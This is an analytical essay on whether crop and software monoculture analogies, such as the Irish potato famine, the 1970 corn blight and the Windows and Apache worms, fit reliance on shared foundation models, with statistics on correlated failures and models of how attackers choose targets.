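# Where Crop and Software Monoculture Analogies Mislead About Dependence on Foundation Models

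## The monoculture argument and its parts

In agriculture, a monoculture is a planting of a single crop or, more narrowly, a single variety. Computer security specialists borrowed the word in the early 2000s for networks in which nearly every machine runs the same software, and since about 2021 researchers have used it for organisations that rely on the same artificial intelligence (AI) model. The worry in each setting is that a shared weakness could cause many failures at once. Whether that reasoning applies to AI depends on how developers build the models and how people access them.

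### What users of a foundation model share

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term *foundation model* for a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. During training, a program feeds in examples of text, images or sound, measures the error in the model's output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting behaviour is stored in the weights rather than written by anyone as instructions, so two copies with the same weights are the same model, even if they have different product names.

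Most organisations start from somebody else's model because training one from scratch is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that the first stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Developers can adapt a model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For example, a medical supplier might continue training a general model on radiological images. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student learns to imitate the teacher without receiving its weights. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example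 of how one model can derive from several companies' work. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The resulting Llama versions have Meta's name and starting weights, but their manner of reasoning comes from DeepSeek.

A finished product usually combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search, and filters that block some inputs and outputs. So two firms can build quite different systems on the same model. They can also access it in different ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and the provider can change it for every user at once. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download and keep, so no one can recall or update every copy.

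### From potatoes to Windows to AI

The usual crop story is Irish. Bruce Schneier, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, tells it in its standard form. Irish farmers in the 1840s depended on one variety of potato, and because potatoes grow from pieces of other potatoes, the plants were genetically identical. When the rot *Phytophthora infestans* arrived in 1845, what killed one plant could kill the next. Schneier sets this against South America, where growers traditionally kept many varieties, each suited to its own soil and climate, and where a single disease had less to work with. (The other stock example is the American corn epidemic of 1970.)

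The software version of the argument goes back to *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on the security risks of Microsoft's dominance. *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (Ward, 2003), a trade-press article published the day the report was released, introduced "monoculture" to readers as a new term. An attacker who finds a hole in one copy of Windows has found it in every similar copy, and a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can use that hole each time. Schneier, one of the report's seven signatories, later doubted how well the comparison with potatoes fits. He points out that the Storm worm reached between one and ten million of its more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Machines with the same operating system sat behind different firewalls and had different antivirus programs and updates, a kind of variety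 that the Irish potato field lacked.

Both stories were in circulation when AI researchers adopted the word. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They trace the idea from crops that fall to a single pathogen, through computer security, to software that screens applicants for jobs and loans, although their own model describes a harm that requires no shock or breakdown. They also quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who had already compared credit scoring before the financial crisis to monocultural farming. In the same year, Bommasani and colleagues applied the term to foundation models, though their analogy was a faulty part in many cars or aeroplanes.

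Since then, writers have mostly repeated the analogy without examining it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) likens legal institutions that share an algorithm to "biological monocultures" but doesn't develop the comparison. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention genetic diversity and identical software in one sentence of their opening paragraph. Raghavan, one of the two people who defined algorithmic monoculture, is now more careful. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call the farming comparison obvious, warn readers against being convinced by "a quick analogy with agriculture", and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

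### The argument in five steps

Without the potatoes and the worms, the argument runs like this:

1. Many users share a component.
2. The component has a flaw.
3. Something sets the flaw off.
4. Many users suffer the failure together.
5. Variety would have limited the loss.

Foundation models clearly satisfy the opening of this argument, since many people use a few of them and no developer claims to have built one without flaws. But so does almost any standardised product, from brake pads to tax software, and potato blight is a poor guide to planning for a brake defect. The Irish blight was so destructive because it was a living organism that multiplied in each plant it killed and then spread to the next. A Windows worm works in a similar way, since every infected machine helps to infect others. Bad brakes don't spread from car to car, but they can still turn up in thousands of cars because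 the factory fitted the same part to all of them.

The difference affects which remedy will work. Planting fields farther apart slows a blight, and disconnecting infected machines slows a worm. Neither measure has an equivalent for the defective brakes, which have to be recalled.

An analogy between two cases holds only where the step that causes the harm is present in both, so each kind of failure has to be compared separately. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer about a tax rule to a thousand people who each ask about it. The same flaw harms them all, but nothing has spread from one person to another, so lessons about slowing the spread do not apply. Now suppose someone finds an input that makes the model misbehave and uses it against a thousand businesses. This is much closer to the software case, even though the model, and perhaps the flaw, is the same as in the first example.

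The claim about variety needs the same care, because it concerns what would have happened if there had been more variety. Planting a mix of potatoes helps if the disease that kills one variety spares another. If two rival models have the same flaw, a company that divides its work between them loses roughly as much as it would have with one.

### Four levels of dependence

The word "monoculture" has more than one meaning even in agriculture. Hedden and Raghavan describe it as planting a single crop species, whereas the problem in the Irish potato famine was reliance on a single variety within a species. In writing on AI, the word covers at least four levels of dependence, and evidence about one level may be of little use for assessing another.

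The closest form of sharing is identical weights, where two firms call the same hosted model or each download the same open-weight file. Kleinberg and Raghavan defined this situation, and it most resembles the Irish potato field, since cloned plants and copied files are both exact duplicates. The systems around the weights can still differ. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, mention HireVue, a hiring-software vendor with 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. They add that a vendor may customise its algorithm for each client, and a client may weigh the result against other information.

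The next category is models fine-tuned from one base or distilled from one teacher. The 2022 paper extended "monoculture" to cover similar systems like these as well as identical ones. It hypothesized that systems that share components will fail the same people more often. In the experiments, sharing training data reliably had that effect. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers, and much depended on how they adapted the model to its task. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the work as support for the view that wide adoption of the same foundation model makes exclusion worse, but the experiments showed a less consistent effect.

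Models from different laboratories may resemble one another even if they share no weights, because their developers draw on overlapping data, use nearly identical designs and follow similar recipes in the later stages of training. Testing whether their failures are correlated requires a baseline of independence, the amount of agreement to expect from unconnected models. If three systems are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong on one case in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Any excess is correlated failure. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes such a comparison of nine commercial systems from providers such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft between 2020 and 2022. In every group of competitors, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same item more often than would be expected if their outcomes were independent.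 The researchers could not see the training data or the underlying models, so they could not tell what the systems shared, if anything. The systems are also several generations old by now.

The remaining level is shared hosting or suppliers, which is independent of what a model has learned. Two models with unrelated weights may run in the same data centre, where one power fault stops both. Conversely, ten thousand private copies of an open-weight model share every flaw in the weights, but no single power fault reaches them all. Bommasani and colleagues, in the 2021 passage with the car part, group the two kinds of problem together when they write of a "bias or failure of service" that could ripple outwards from a foundation model. A bias in the weights is present in every copy, while a failure of service affects only the users of the machines that failed.

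### What sharing does to the numbers

Suppose 1,000 users each have a 1% chance of failure on any given day. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day whether or not the users share a model, because the expected total is the sum of the individual chances, however the failures are related. Sharing a model changes the spread around that average. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a day's count and the average.

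If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most days have between 4 and 16 failures, and fewer than one day in 500 has more than 20. If all the users always fail together, nobody fails on 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The standard deviation is then 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

As a result, the shared arrangement looks better most of the time. If failures were independent, a day without any would come about once in 63 years. When everyone fails together, the chance of going a hundred days without a failure is better than one in three, so a clean record over a few months is poor evidence of safety.

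Each user faces a 1% risk either way. Whether the extra spread does harm depends on how the losses combine. If a thousand failures on one day do as much harm as ten failures on each of a hundred days, sharing does no extra harm over the long run. In a famine, simultaneous failures do more harm, because when every field in the district fails, no neighbour has potatoes to sell. A hospital that loses its AI model for a day may be able to send work elsewhere, but only if the other site still has a working model or enough staff to do without one.

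Sharing a model can also change the 1% chance of failure. Schneier argues that one operating system run by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert administrators. If pooling everyone's effort on one model cut the chance of failure to 0.5%, the expected number of failures would drop to 5 a day, but the standard deviation would still be about 70. Society would have fewer failures on average but worse bad days, and arithmetic can't determine whether it should prefer that outcome.

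Real users' failures will mostly be neither independent nor perfectly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' failures, 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always coincide, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of failures among n users with failure chance p is n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]. The last bracket grows with the number of users, so even a small correlation greatly increases the variance when there are many users. In the example with a 1% failure chance, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32. Models from different laboratories could therefore usually fail on different cases and still give their users' failures ten times the standard deviation expected under independence.

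## Pathogens that adapt to a uniform crop

A disease that can infect one plant in a field of clones can infect them all, and most retellings of the monoculture story cover only this risk. Plant pathologists also worry that planting one variety across a whole region gradually changes the diseases there. The more widely farmers grow the variety, the greater the advantage for any pathogen that can attack it. This feedback explains why uniform crops tend to fail repeatedly, but it is missing from all five steps of the monoculture argument.

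### How a resistant variety loses its resistance

Breeders protect crops from disease largely through resistance genes. Burdon, Barrett and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding deployment of resistance in cereals using evolutionary principles*, distinguish major genes from minor ones. A single major gene can block infection almost completely, but only by certain races of a pathogen (a race is a strain defined by which plants it can infect). Minor genes have small effects that add up to slow a disease without stopping it, and they work against every race. Breeders concentrated on major genes at first because the protection was immediate and obvious.

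A single mutation in a pathogen can be enough to defeat a major resistance gene. *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control* (Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues, 2023) simulates this for downy mildew on grapevines. Ordinary mildew in the simulation cannot infect a resistant vine, but occasionally a new spore carries a mutation that lets it do so. Where nobody grows the resistant vine, the mutation is useless and may be a handicap, because the mutant can be worse than its relatives at infecting ordinary vines. Once growers plant the resistant vine, the mutant has hosts with no competitors on them. It multiplies on them, and its spores drift into neighbouring vineyards. If those contain the same vine, the process repeats until the mutant becomes the common form.

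A simplified version of these rules shows why the planted area matters. Suppose spores land at random, the resistant variety covers a share φ of the land, and the mutation reduces a spore's success on ordinary plants by a fraction θ. An ordinary spore can succeed only on the remaining 1 − φ of the land. A mutant succeeds on all of the resistant land and, at a reduced rate, on the rest, for a total of φ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ). The mutant does better than the ordinary form whenever φ exceeds θ/(1 + θ).

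If the handicap is 25%, the threshold is 20% of the land. When the resistant variety covers 10% of the land, the mutant scores 0.775 and the ordinary form 0.9, so the mutant dwindles. When the variety covers 80%, the mutant scores 0.95 and the ordinary form 0.2, so the mutant has almost five times as many opportunities. Real spores mostly land close to where they started, so this threshold is too crude for planning a vineyard. But it shows how a variety that is safe while rare can lose its protection because more growers plant it.

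Plant pathologists call the result a boom-and-bust cycle. A new resistant variety does well, farmers adopt it widely, a matching race of the pathogen takes over, and breeders have to release another variety with another gene. Burdon and colleagues give the example of blackleg, a fungal disease of canola. In Europe and Australia, a range of major genes stopped protecting the crop within three to five years, while minor-gene resistance kept working. Similarly, Pentland Dell, a widely grown potato variety with resistance genes from a wild relative, had lost its protection against blight by 1969. *The socio-economic challenges of managing pathogen evolution in agriculture* (Geffersa, Burdon and colleagues, 2023) reports that resistance often fails only a few years after farmers start to rely on it, and that breeders are using up a finite stock of unused genes.

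The usual name for this, "breakdown of resistance", is slightly misleading. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* explains that the pathogen has changed, not the crop, whose resistance gene still works against the pathogen's old form.

How fast pathogens adapt to a uniform crop and spread depends on their biology. Windborne mildews overcome single resistance genes quickly, but a new race of a soil fungus may stay in one field for decades. Combinations of resistance genes helped keep American wheat free of a widespread stem rust epidemic for about three decades after the late 1950s. Growers can also slow pathogens by mixing varieties with different resistance genes, so that a spore from one plant often lands on another it cannot infect.

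### The corn epidemic of 1970

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines, and the seed company has to keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. At first, companies paid crews to pull off the pollen-producing tassels by hand. In the 1960s, most switched to plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or T cytoplasm, which made no working pollen.

Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, contains mitochondria, which supply energy and have a few genes of their own. A corn plant gets its nuclear genes from both parents but its cytoplasm only from the seed-bearing parent, so companies could sell many hybrids with different nuclear genes and the same T cytoplasm. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account of the 1970 and 1971 seasons, estimates that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had T cytoplasm.

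Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, saw the danger that spring. Shike's *When the Corn Died* quotes him acknowledging the variety among American hybrids but warning that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". Popular accounts often omit this detail. Evosite's teaching page *Monoculture and the Irish Potato Famine* wrongly blames "a single corn variety", when farmers had many varieties and nearly all of them contained the same cytoplasm.

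The mitochondria in T cytoplasm have a gene called T-urf13, which arose when pieces of two other genes joined by accident. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* reports that most of it comes from DNA that does not normally code for any protein. The resulting protein sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion and makes the plant male-sterile, the trait seed companies wanted. It also makes the plant sensitive to certain fungal toxins. When a suitable molecule binds to the protein, pores open in the membrane and the cell dies, according to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* (2026).

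The disease that exploited this, southern corn leaf blight, is caused by the fungus *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*, which had been a minor nuisance in the United States for decades. The new form, race T, differed from the old race O in producing T-toxin, which acts on the mitochondria of T-cytoplasm corn, so a hybrid's nuclear genes hardly mattered.

In 1969, observers noticed unusually severe damage to T-cytoplasm corn in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. Hooker saw it that autumn, but the seed for 1970 was already in storage. Between late February and June 1970, the blight spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and neighbouring states. Moist winds then carried enormous numbers of spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and later into Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa. By late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.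 Drought held it back in the western Corn Belt. One Indiana farmer planted 15 acres of a hybrid that its breeder had not yet converted to T cytoplasm, and Shike reports that other farmers drove from all over to see the healthy field.

Most estimates put the loss at about 15 or 16% of the national crop, though Shike's article gives 25%. Bauer's figure comes from comparing the harvest with the forecast of 4.8 billion bushels. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels short, partly because of drought. Losing a sixth of the crop was serious, but many retellings make the loss sound nearly total. The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) describes a reader who once showed an audience about 70 years of American corn yields with the dates removed and asked them to find the blight year, which nobody could do. The blogger tried the same exercise and agreed that 1970 did not look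 very extraordinary, but still blamed genetic uniformity for the epidemic.

The recovery was quick. Seed companies went back to normal cytoplasm and to pulling tassels, and they grew extra seed over the winter. But in 1971 they still had only enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half a crop. Some farmers planted grain from their own bins, and companies sold new hybrids without their usual long testing.

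Yet 1971 produced the highest yields on record up to then. The new seed helped, particularly because growers planted more of it in the areas that the blight had hit hardest, but Bauer considers the weather the most important factor. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 to 14 days early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August then slowed the fungus. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970. In late August, about 55% of the acreage in the monitored part of the region still had slight or mild infection, and only about 5% had severe infection. With another hot, wet summer, 1971 might have been a second bad year.

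The problem was over by the 1972 planting season. Race T then disappeared from the fields, according to Haridas, González and colleagues (2023) in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*. Race T competes poorly with race O unless it has T-cytoplasm corn to feed on, so it lost its advantage when farmers stopped planting that corn. This is the best evidence from the episode that the planted area sustained the disease.

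### Bad luck or bad breeding?

The 1970 southern corn leaf blight epidemic is usually taught as a blunder by breeders. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, blames over-reliance on T cytoplasm and warns the seed industry never to narrow a crop's genetics so far again. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, disagree that it was a grievous error. They describe the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky result of a technical advance meant to make seed production more efficient. They also note that it lasted a single year, and they cite the response as an example of well-run public research.

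Bauer notes that when companies first bred T cytoplasm into their hybrids, nobody knew it made corn susceptible to the fungus. The epidemic became widespread only because susceptible corn, a virulent fungus and favourable weather occurred together. Two odd genetic accidents also had to coincide. One created the gene T-urf13 in corn, and the other enabled the fungus to make a toxin that acts on that gene's protein. The Joint Genome Institute's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus race T strain C4* calls this an "unfortunate confluence".

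But the seed trade had a warning, which Wisconsin plant pathologist Gayle Worf describes in UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). In the autumn of 1967 a seed producer reported strange symptoms caused by a different fungus, and Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, named the disease yellow leaf blight. After a cool, wet spring in 1968, they noticed that T-cytoplasm plants in the crossing fields were badly blighted while the male plants beside them were almost untouched. So they planted pairs of inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, and found that the lines with T cytoplasm were susceptible and the others resistant. That autumn Worf advised a meeting of seed producers to go back to normal cytoplasm on vulnerable sites, and the main distributor of inbred seed shouted at him.

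This shows that the common part had already failed once in the field. It hardly proves that the industry ignored a forecast of the 1970 epidemic, because yellow leaf blight is a different disease from southern corn leaf blight and Worf's advice covered only some sites. Sources also disagree about how new race T was. Bruns writes that the mutation was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, while Haridas and colleagues describe the race as never seen before the epidemic. If Bruns is right, the industry had nine years to notice the mutation before the epidemic.

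Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, searched the genomes of other fungi for race T's toxin genes and found versions of them in nine more species. The genes sit close together in those species but are scattered in race T. Condon and colleagues conclude from this and from the genes' family tree that the gene group is probably ancient and that the corn fungus acquired it from another species.

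Haridas and colleagues then sequenced four race T strains from places far apart and found the ten known toxin genes in the same positions in all four. Race T therefore seems to have arisen only once, but the date is unknown. Either the fungus picked up the genes around the time of the epidemic, or race T was already in the fields, too rare for anyone to notice, until T-cytoplasm corn gave it an advantage.

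Neither possibility fits the simplest version of the lesson, in which uniform corn creates a new disease. Planting a crop can't put toxin genes into a fungus, but it can allow a rare fungus that already has them to cause an epidemic. The fungus behind yellow leaf blight makes a toxin with the same specificity, and Condon and colleagues found that the two fungi had not exchanged the relevant DNA at the time of the epidemic. Two separate diseases of T-cytoplasm corn within about three years look less like pure chance than a single disease would.

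Balint-Kurti and Pataky have a strong case that breeders were not to blame, since no breeder in the early 1960s could have been expected to foresee a toxin that nobody had described. But bad luck explains only why race T appeared when it did, not why there was suitable corn for it from Florida to Minnesota. If T cytoplasm had been in 10% of the crop, the same bad luck would have done far less damage.

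### What Ireland grew in 1845

The Irish potato crop is a weaker example of uniformity. In *The Lumper Indicted*, Ó Gráda concludes that it was more varied than historians had allowed for. The popular version, repeated by the educational website In Time and Place, is that Irish farmers grew only one variety, the Lumper. The Lumper came from Scotland in the early 1800s and spread quickly because it gave large crops, tolerated poor soil and seemed reliable. By the 1840s it was dominant, especially in the west and among the poor, but better-off people still ate Apples, Cups and Minions. When the Irish Folklore Commission asked about the famine in 1945 and 1946, people remembered many other names, including Skerry Blues, Thistlewhippers and Millers' Thumbs. Ó Gráda reaches his conclusion even though some of those memories are unreliable and one potato could have several local names.

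According to Ó Gráda, all the other commonly sown potatoes succumbed to the blight as well, so growing different varieties offered no protection. The Irish Garden Plant Society's *A Heritage of Beauty* (2019) records that the Irish Apple, a widely planted potato praised since the previous century, perished in the late 1840s.

Potatoes did no better elsewhere in Europe. Observers first detected the blight in Belgium at the end of June 1845. RTÉ's *Between two worlds* reports that Belgium lost almost 90% of its potatoes that year, while Ireland, which supposedly grew only one variety, lost about 30%. Ireland lost less mainly because the disease arrived there some weeks later. In 1846 Ireland lost more than three-quarters of its crop and Prussia lost half. These losses depended on timing and weather as well as on the plants, so they don't show which varieties were more resistant. But they give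 no sign that any country widely grew a resistant potato.

The likely explanation is that European potatoes had never been exposed to the disease. The crop had grown in Europe for about three centuries without it, so neither farmers nor natural selection had favored plants that could survive it. A comment on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog argues on these grounds that more varieties would not have helped. It quotes a potato researcher, Niederhauser, who reported in 1991 that forty years of field tests in central Mexico had found no immune potato species, wild or cultivated.

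That may be slightly too strong, because a plant can be less susceptible without being immune, and the same commenter mentions a species that copes better than others in bad years. Ó Gráda also accepts that the Lumper had poor resistance. Losses might have been somewhat smaller with a different mix of potatoes, but there is no good evidence that any mix available in 1845 would have prevented the disaster.

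The blight itself, however, was highly uniform. *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage* (Yoshida et al., 2013) compared DNA from dried 19th-century leaves with modern samples and concluded that a single strain caused the epidemic and persisted for more than 50 years. *Global historic pandemics caused by the FAM-1 genotype of Phytophthora infestans* (Saville and Ristaino, 2021) found the famine lineage in about 73% of 140 preserved specimens from six continents. The strain also came to Europe from abroad, so Irish potato fields did not select for it in the way that a widely planted resistant variety selects for pathogens that can overcome its resistance.

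Ireland lacked an alternative to the potato. Ó Gráda cites estimates that a labourer ate between 10 and 14 pounds of potatoes a day, and the poorest had little else to fall back on. About a million people died, for political and economic reasons as well as biological ones. Hedden and Raghavan attribute the problem to reliance on one variety of potato, but the evidence points more towards reliance on the species, and another crop such as oats would have helped more than a second variety of potato.

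Although American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, a fungus virtually wiped them out because they were all susceptible to it. The National Academies consider this case unusual, but it shows that differences between plants help only if they affect whether the disease can take hold.

### Where a model error differs from a blight

Suppose an AI model misreads a date in one of every thousand documents. If its users give it ten thousand documents a day, it makes about ten mistakes, and if they give it ten million, it makes about ten thousand. The total grows a thousandfold, but each user's risk stays the same. In contrast, a corn farmer's chance of blight in 1970 depended on how many other farmers had planted T cytoplasm and how many of their fields were already diseased.

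Ordinary model errors lack every part of this feedback. One misread date does not produce others, and using a model does not, by itself, change its weights, so the error has no way to mutate. Wider use of the model also gives the error no reproductive advantage. A developer may pass an error on to another model through distillation, but that depends on a training decision and doesn't happen faster because the error has affected more people. Attackers are the exception because they adapt, and they have more to gain from attacking a widely used model.

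The boom-and-bust cycle therefore doesn't describe model errors well. Canola breeders who introduce a new major gene have to expect the fungus to adapt to it. A developer's correction to the date problem may be incomplete or cause a new mistake, but date errors don't evolve to get round it. Unlike race T, which faded when farmers stopped planting its host, an error also won't fade when people stop using the model. An old file with the flaw will misread dates just as often in ten years.

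Another part of the corn story, unrelated to evolution, fits foundation models much better. A farmer who wanted to spread the risk in 1970 might sensibly have bought two hybrids with different names and nuclear genes. But if 85% of the corn had T cytoplasm and the farmer chose at random, the chance that both hybrids had it was 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and the blight could then have destroyed both.

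A company that buys two AI products can end up in the same position if both run on the same base model. Counting products overstates the variety, just as counting corn hybrids would have.

A component that several systems share is not necessarily a weakness. The National Academies make this distinction for crops, where uniformity is dangerous only if the uniform trait is also a susceptible one. Arny and Worf could test for susceptibility directly because they had pairs of corn plants that differed only in their cytoplasm. The nearest equivalent for AI is to keep the task and the training data fixed and change only whether the systems share a base model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tried comparisons of this kind, but their results were mixed and much less clear than those from the corn in Wisconsin.

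## Attackers who choose their targets

A fungus adapts to a widely planted crop through random mutation, but a person who attacks computers can compare products before starting, looking up how many people use each one and guessing how much a break-in would earn. Attackers sometimes pass over the most popular product because another is easier to break into, so market share alone is a poor guide to who is in danger.

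### Weighing reward against cost

A simple rule describes the choice:

expected gain = N × v × p − C

N is the number of victims the attacker can reach, v is the average value of a victim to the attacker, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and C is the cost of building and running the attack. A rational attacker picks the target with the largest expected gain and doesn't attack if the expected gain is negative for every target. Popularity mainly affects N, so a product with by far the largest N can still be a worse target than a less popular one.

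In 2008, the security researcher Adam O'Donnell used a simplified version of this rule to estimate when criminals would start attacking Apple's Macs. A 2012 Forbes article by Andy Greenberg, reproduced by MacSurfer, explains the calculation. O'Donnell assumed that PC users ran antivirus software that caught 80% of new malicious programs, that Mac users ran none, and that every computer was equally valuable. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 computers are PCs and 200 are Macs. An attack on PCs gets past the antivirus software on 20% of them, or 160 machines, while an attack on Macs gets all 200, so Macs are the better target. If only 100 of the 1,000 are Macs, PCs are the better target by 180 to 100. The two are equally good targets when Macs have a sixth of the market, or about 16.7%.

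Criminals did not wait that long. In April 2012 a malicious program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs, when Macs had only about 11% of the market, as ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) points out. Greenberg's explanation is that better antivirus software on PCs had made Macs more attractive targets. If that software detects 93% of attacks, the threshold for attacking Macs falls to a market share of about 6.5%. Out of 1,000 computers, an attack on the 890 PCs would then succeed on about 62, while an attack on the 110 Macs would succeed on all of them.

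This correction implies that Macs should have been attacked slightly earlier than they were, because they had passed 6.5% years before Flashback. The cost of switching probably accounts for some of the delay. According to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, criminals could buy malicious software for Windows on the black market, but those attacking Macs had to build their own tools. Suppose there are a million computers and each infected one is worth $1. The Mac attack would bring in $110,000 and the PC attack $62,300, so a criminal who already had PC tools would gain by switching only if Mac tools cost less than $47,700. Luck also helped Flashback, which used a flaw in Java that Apple took 48 days to fix after Oracle, the company behind Java, had released its own update.

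The effort of writing attacks also helps to explain why attackers leave most known flaws alone. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that because a new attack takes much more work to write than an old one takes to reuse, people who attack large numbers of machines will keep using what they have until owners have patched most of the vulnerable ones. It predicts that such attackers will mostly use a single flaw in each version of a program, prefer simple flaws, and be slow to adopt new ones. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported these predictions. Earlier research cited there found that only about 100 of some 50,000 publicly listed flaws accounted for the actual risk. In a fungus, by contrast, mutations arise whether or not the existing form is still doing well.

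Those data predate AI tools that help people write attacks. If such tools reduce C, the rule implies that many neglected flaws and smaller products will become worth attacking.

Allodi and colleagues exclude the few highly skilled groups that go after a small number of valuable victims. Such a group will pay for an attack tailored to one bank or ministry. N may be 1, but v is very large, so the victim gains little from using an unusual product.

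The rule treats popularity as fixed, but security can affect which product people choose. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models two competing platforms that decide how heavily to defend themselves, users who choose a platform, and hackers who choose which platform to attack. Users benefit from being on the same platform as others, and they lose that benefit when an attack succeeds. In the model, a platform draws more hackers as its market share grows, whatever its defences. This is compatible with the Mac example, because a platform can become more attractive to attackers as it grows and still be a less attractive target than a smaller rival.

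In Arce's model, better security deters hackers but also attracts users, and a larger platform lets hackers operate on a larger scale. Extra security can therefore increase the incentive to attack. This result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The effect may also be weaker for foundation models than for social networks, since a person who asks a model to summarise a contract gains little from other people using the same model.

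### Did Apache escape?

The web servers of the early 2000s offer a test of whether popularity attracts attacks. A web server is the program that sends a site's pages to visitors. The most widely used was Apache, and its main rival was Microsoft's Internet Information Services (IIS). In January 2004, the software developer Mike Gunderloy wrote in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* that Apache ran more sites than IIS but had not suffered similar worms, "at least, not yet". He concluded that popularity could not explain Microsoft's troubles, and blamed shoddy code and the many clever, malicious people who disliked the company.

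Gunderloy was right about the number of sites. Netcraft's *January 2004 Web Server Survey* (2004) gave Apache 69% of active sites and Microsoft 23%. But worms infect machines, and one machine can host thousands of small sites. A count of sites also doesn't measure how valuable each one is. Port80 Software, which sold tools for IIS and so had a commercial reason to make it look good, surveyed large companies instead. Bekker (2004) reports in *Web Server Survey Finds IIS Powers More High-Traffic Sites Than Apache* that 53.4% of Fortune 1000 companies ran IIS and 19.4% ran Apache. Among the 1,000 busiest sites, IIS had a narrower lead of 43.1% to 39.7%. An attacker who cared about big companies could reasonably have preferred to target IIS.

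He was wrong if he meant that Apache had no worms. In September 2002, sixteen months before his article, a worm called Slapper spread among Apache servers. CERT/CC (2002), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that issued security warnings, had reports of thousands of infections. The security company F-Secure compared Slapper to Scalper, an Apache worm that had appeared that June.

These worms were much smaller than the ones that hit Microsoft's server. LWN's *That OpenSSL Worm* reports that Slapper had infected 13,000 servers after the first weekend and at least 30,000 two days later. Code Red, which attacked IIS in 2001, infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC). Gunderloy's point therefore holds as a claim about size, since Code Red was at least ten times as large as Slapper.

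Part of the difference was that Slapper could infect only a small share of the machines running Apache. It exploited a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic, and it worked only on Linux machines with Intel chips. F-Secure estimated that Apache ran more than 60% of public sites but that fewer than 10% of those installations had encryption switched on. At most about 6% of public sites were therefore vulnerable, and fewer after excluding those that ran other operating systems or had installed the fix. These sites were more valuable than average because shops and banks were the main users of encryption.

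Two months after Gunderloy's article, another worm, Witty, attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems, a day after the company announced a flaw in them. Using a niche product did not protect the victims, who had been careful enough to run a firewall. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that only about 12,000 vulnerable computers existed, and the worm infected most of them within 45 minutes.

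Witty overwrote random parts of its victims' hard disks. This offered no obvious way to make money, so its author must have valued something else. The example exposes a weakness in the target-choice rule. If v can include fame, spite or a dislike of Microsoft, some value of v will explain almost any attack after it happens. The rule can help predict attacks only when someone can estimate v beforehand, as with criminals who sell stolen card numbers.

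### What uniformity does to different attacks

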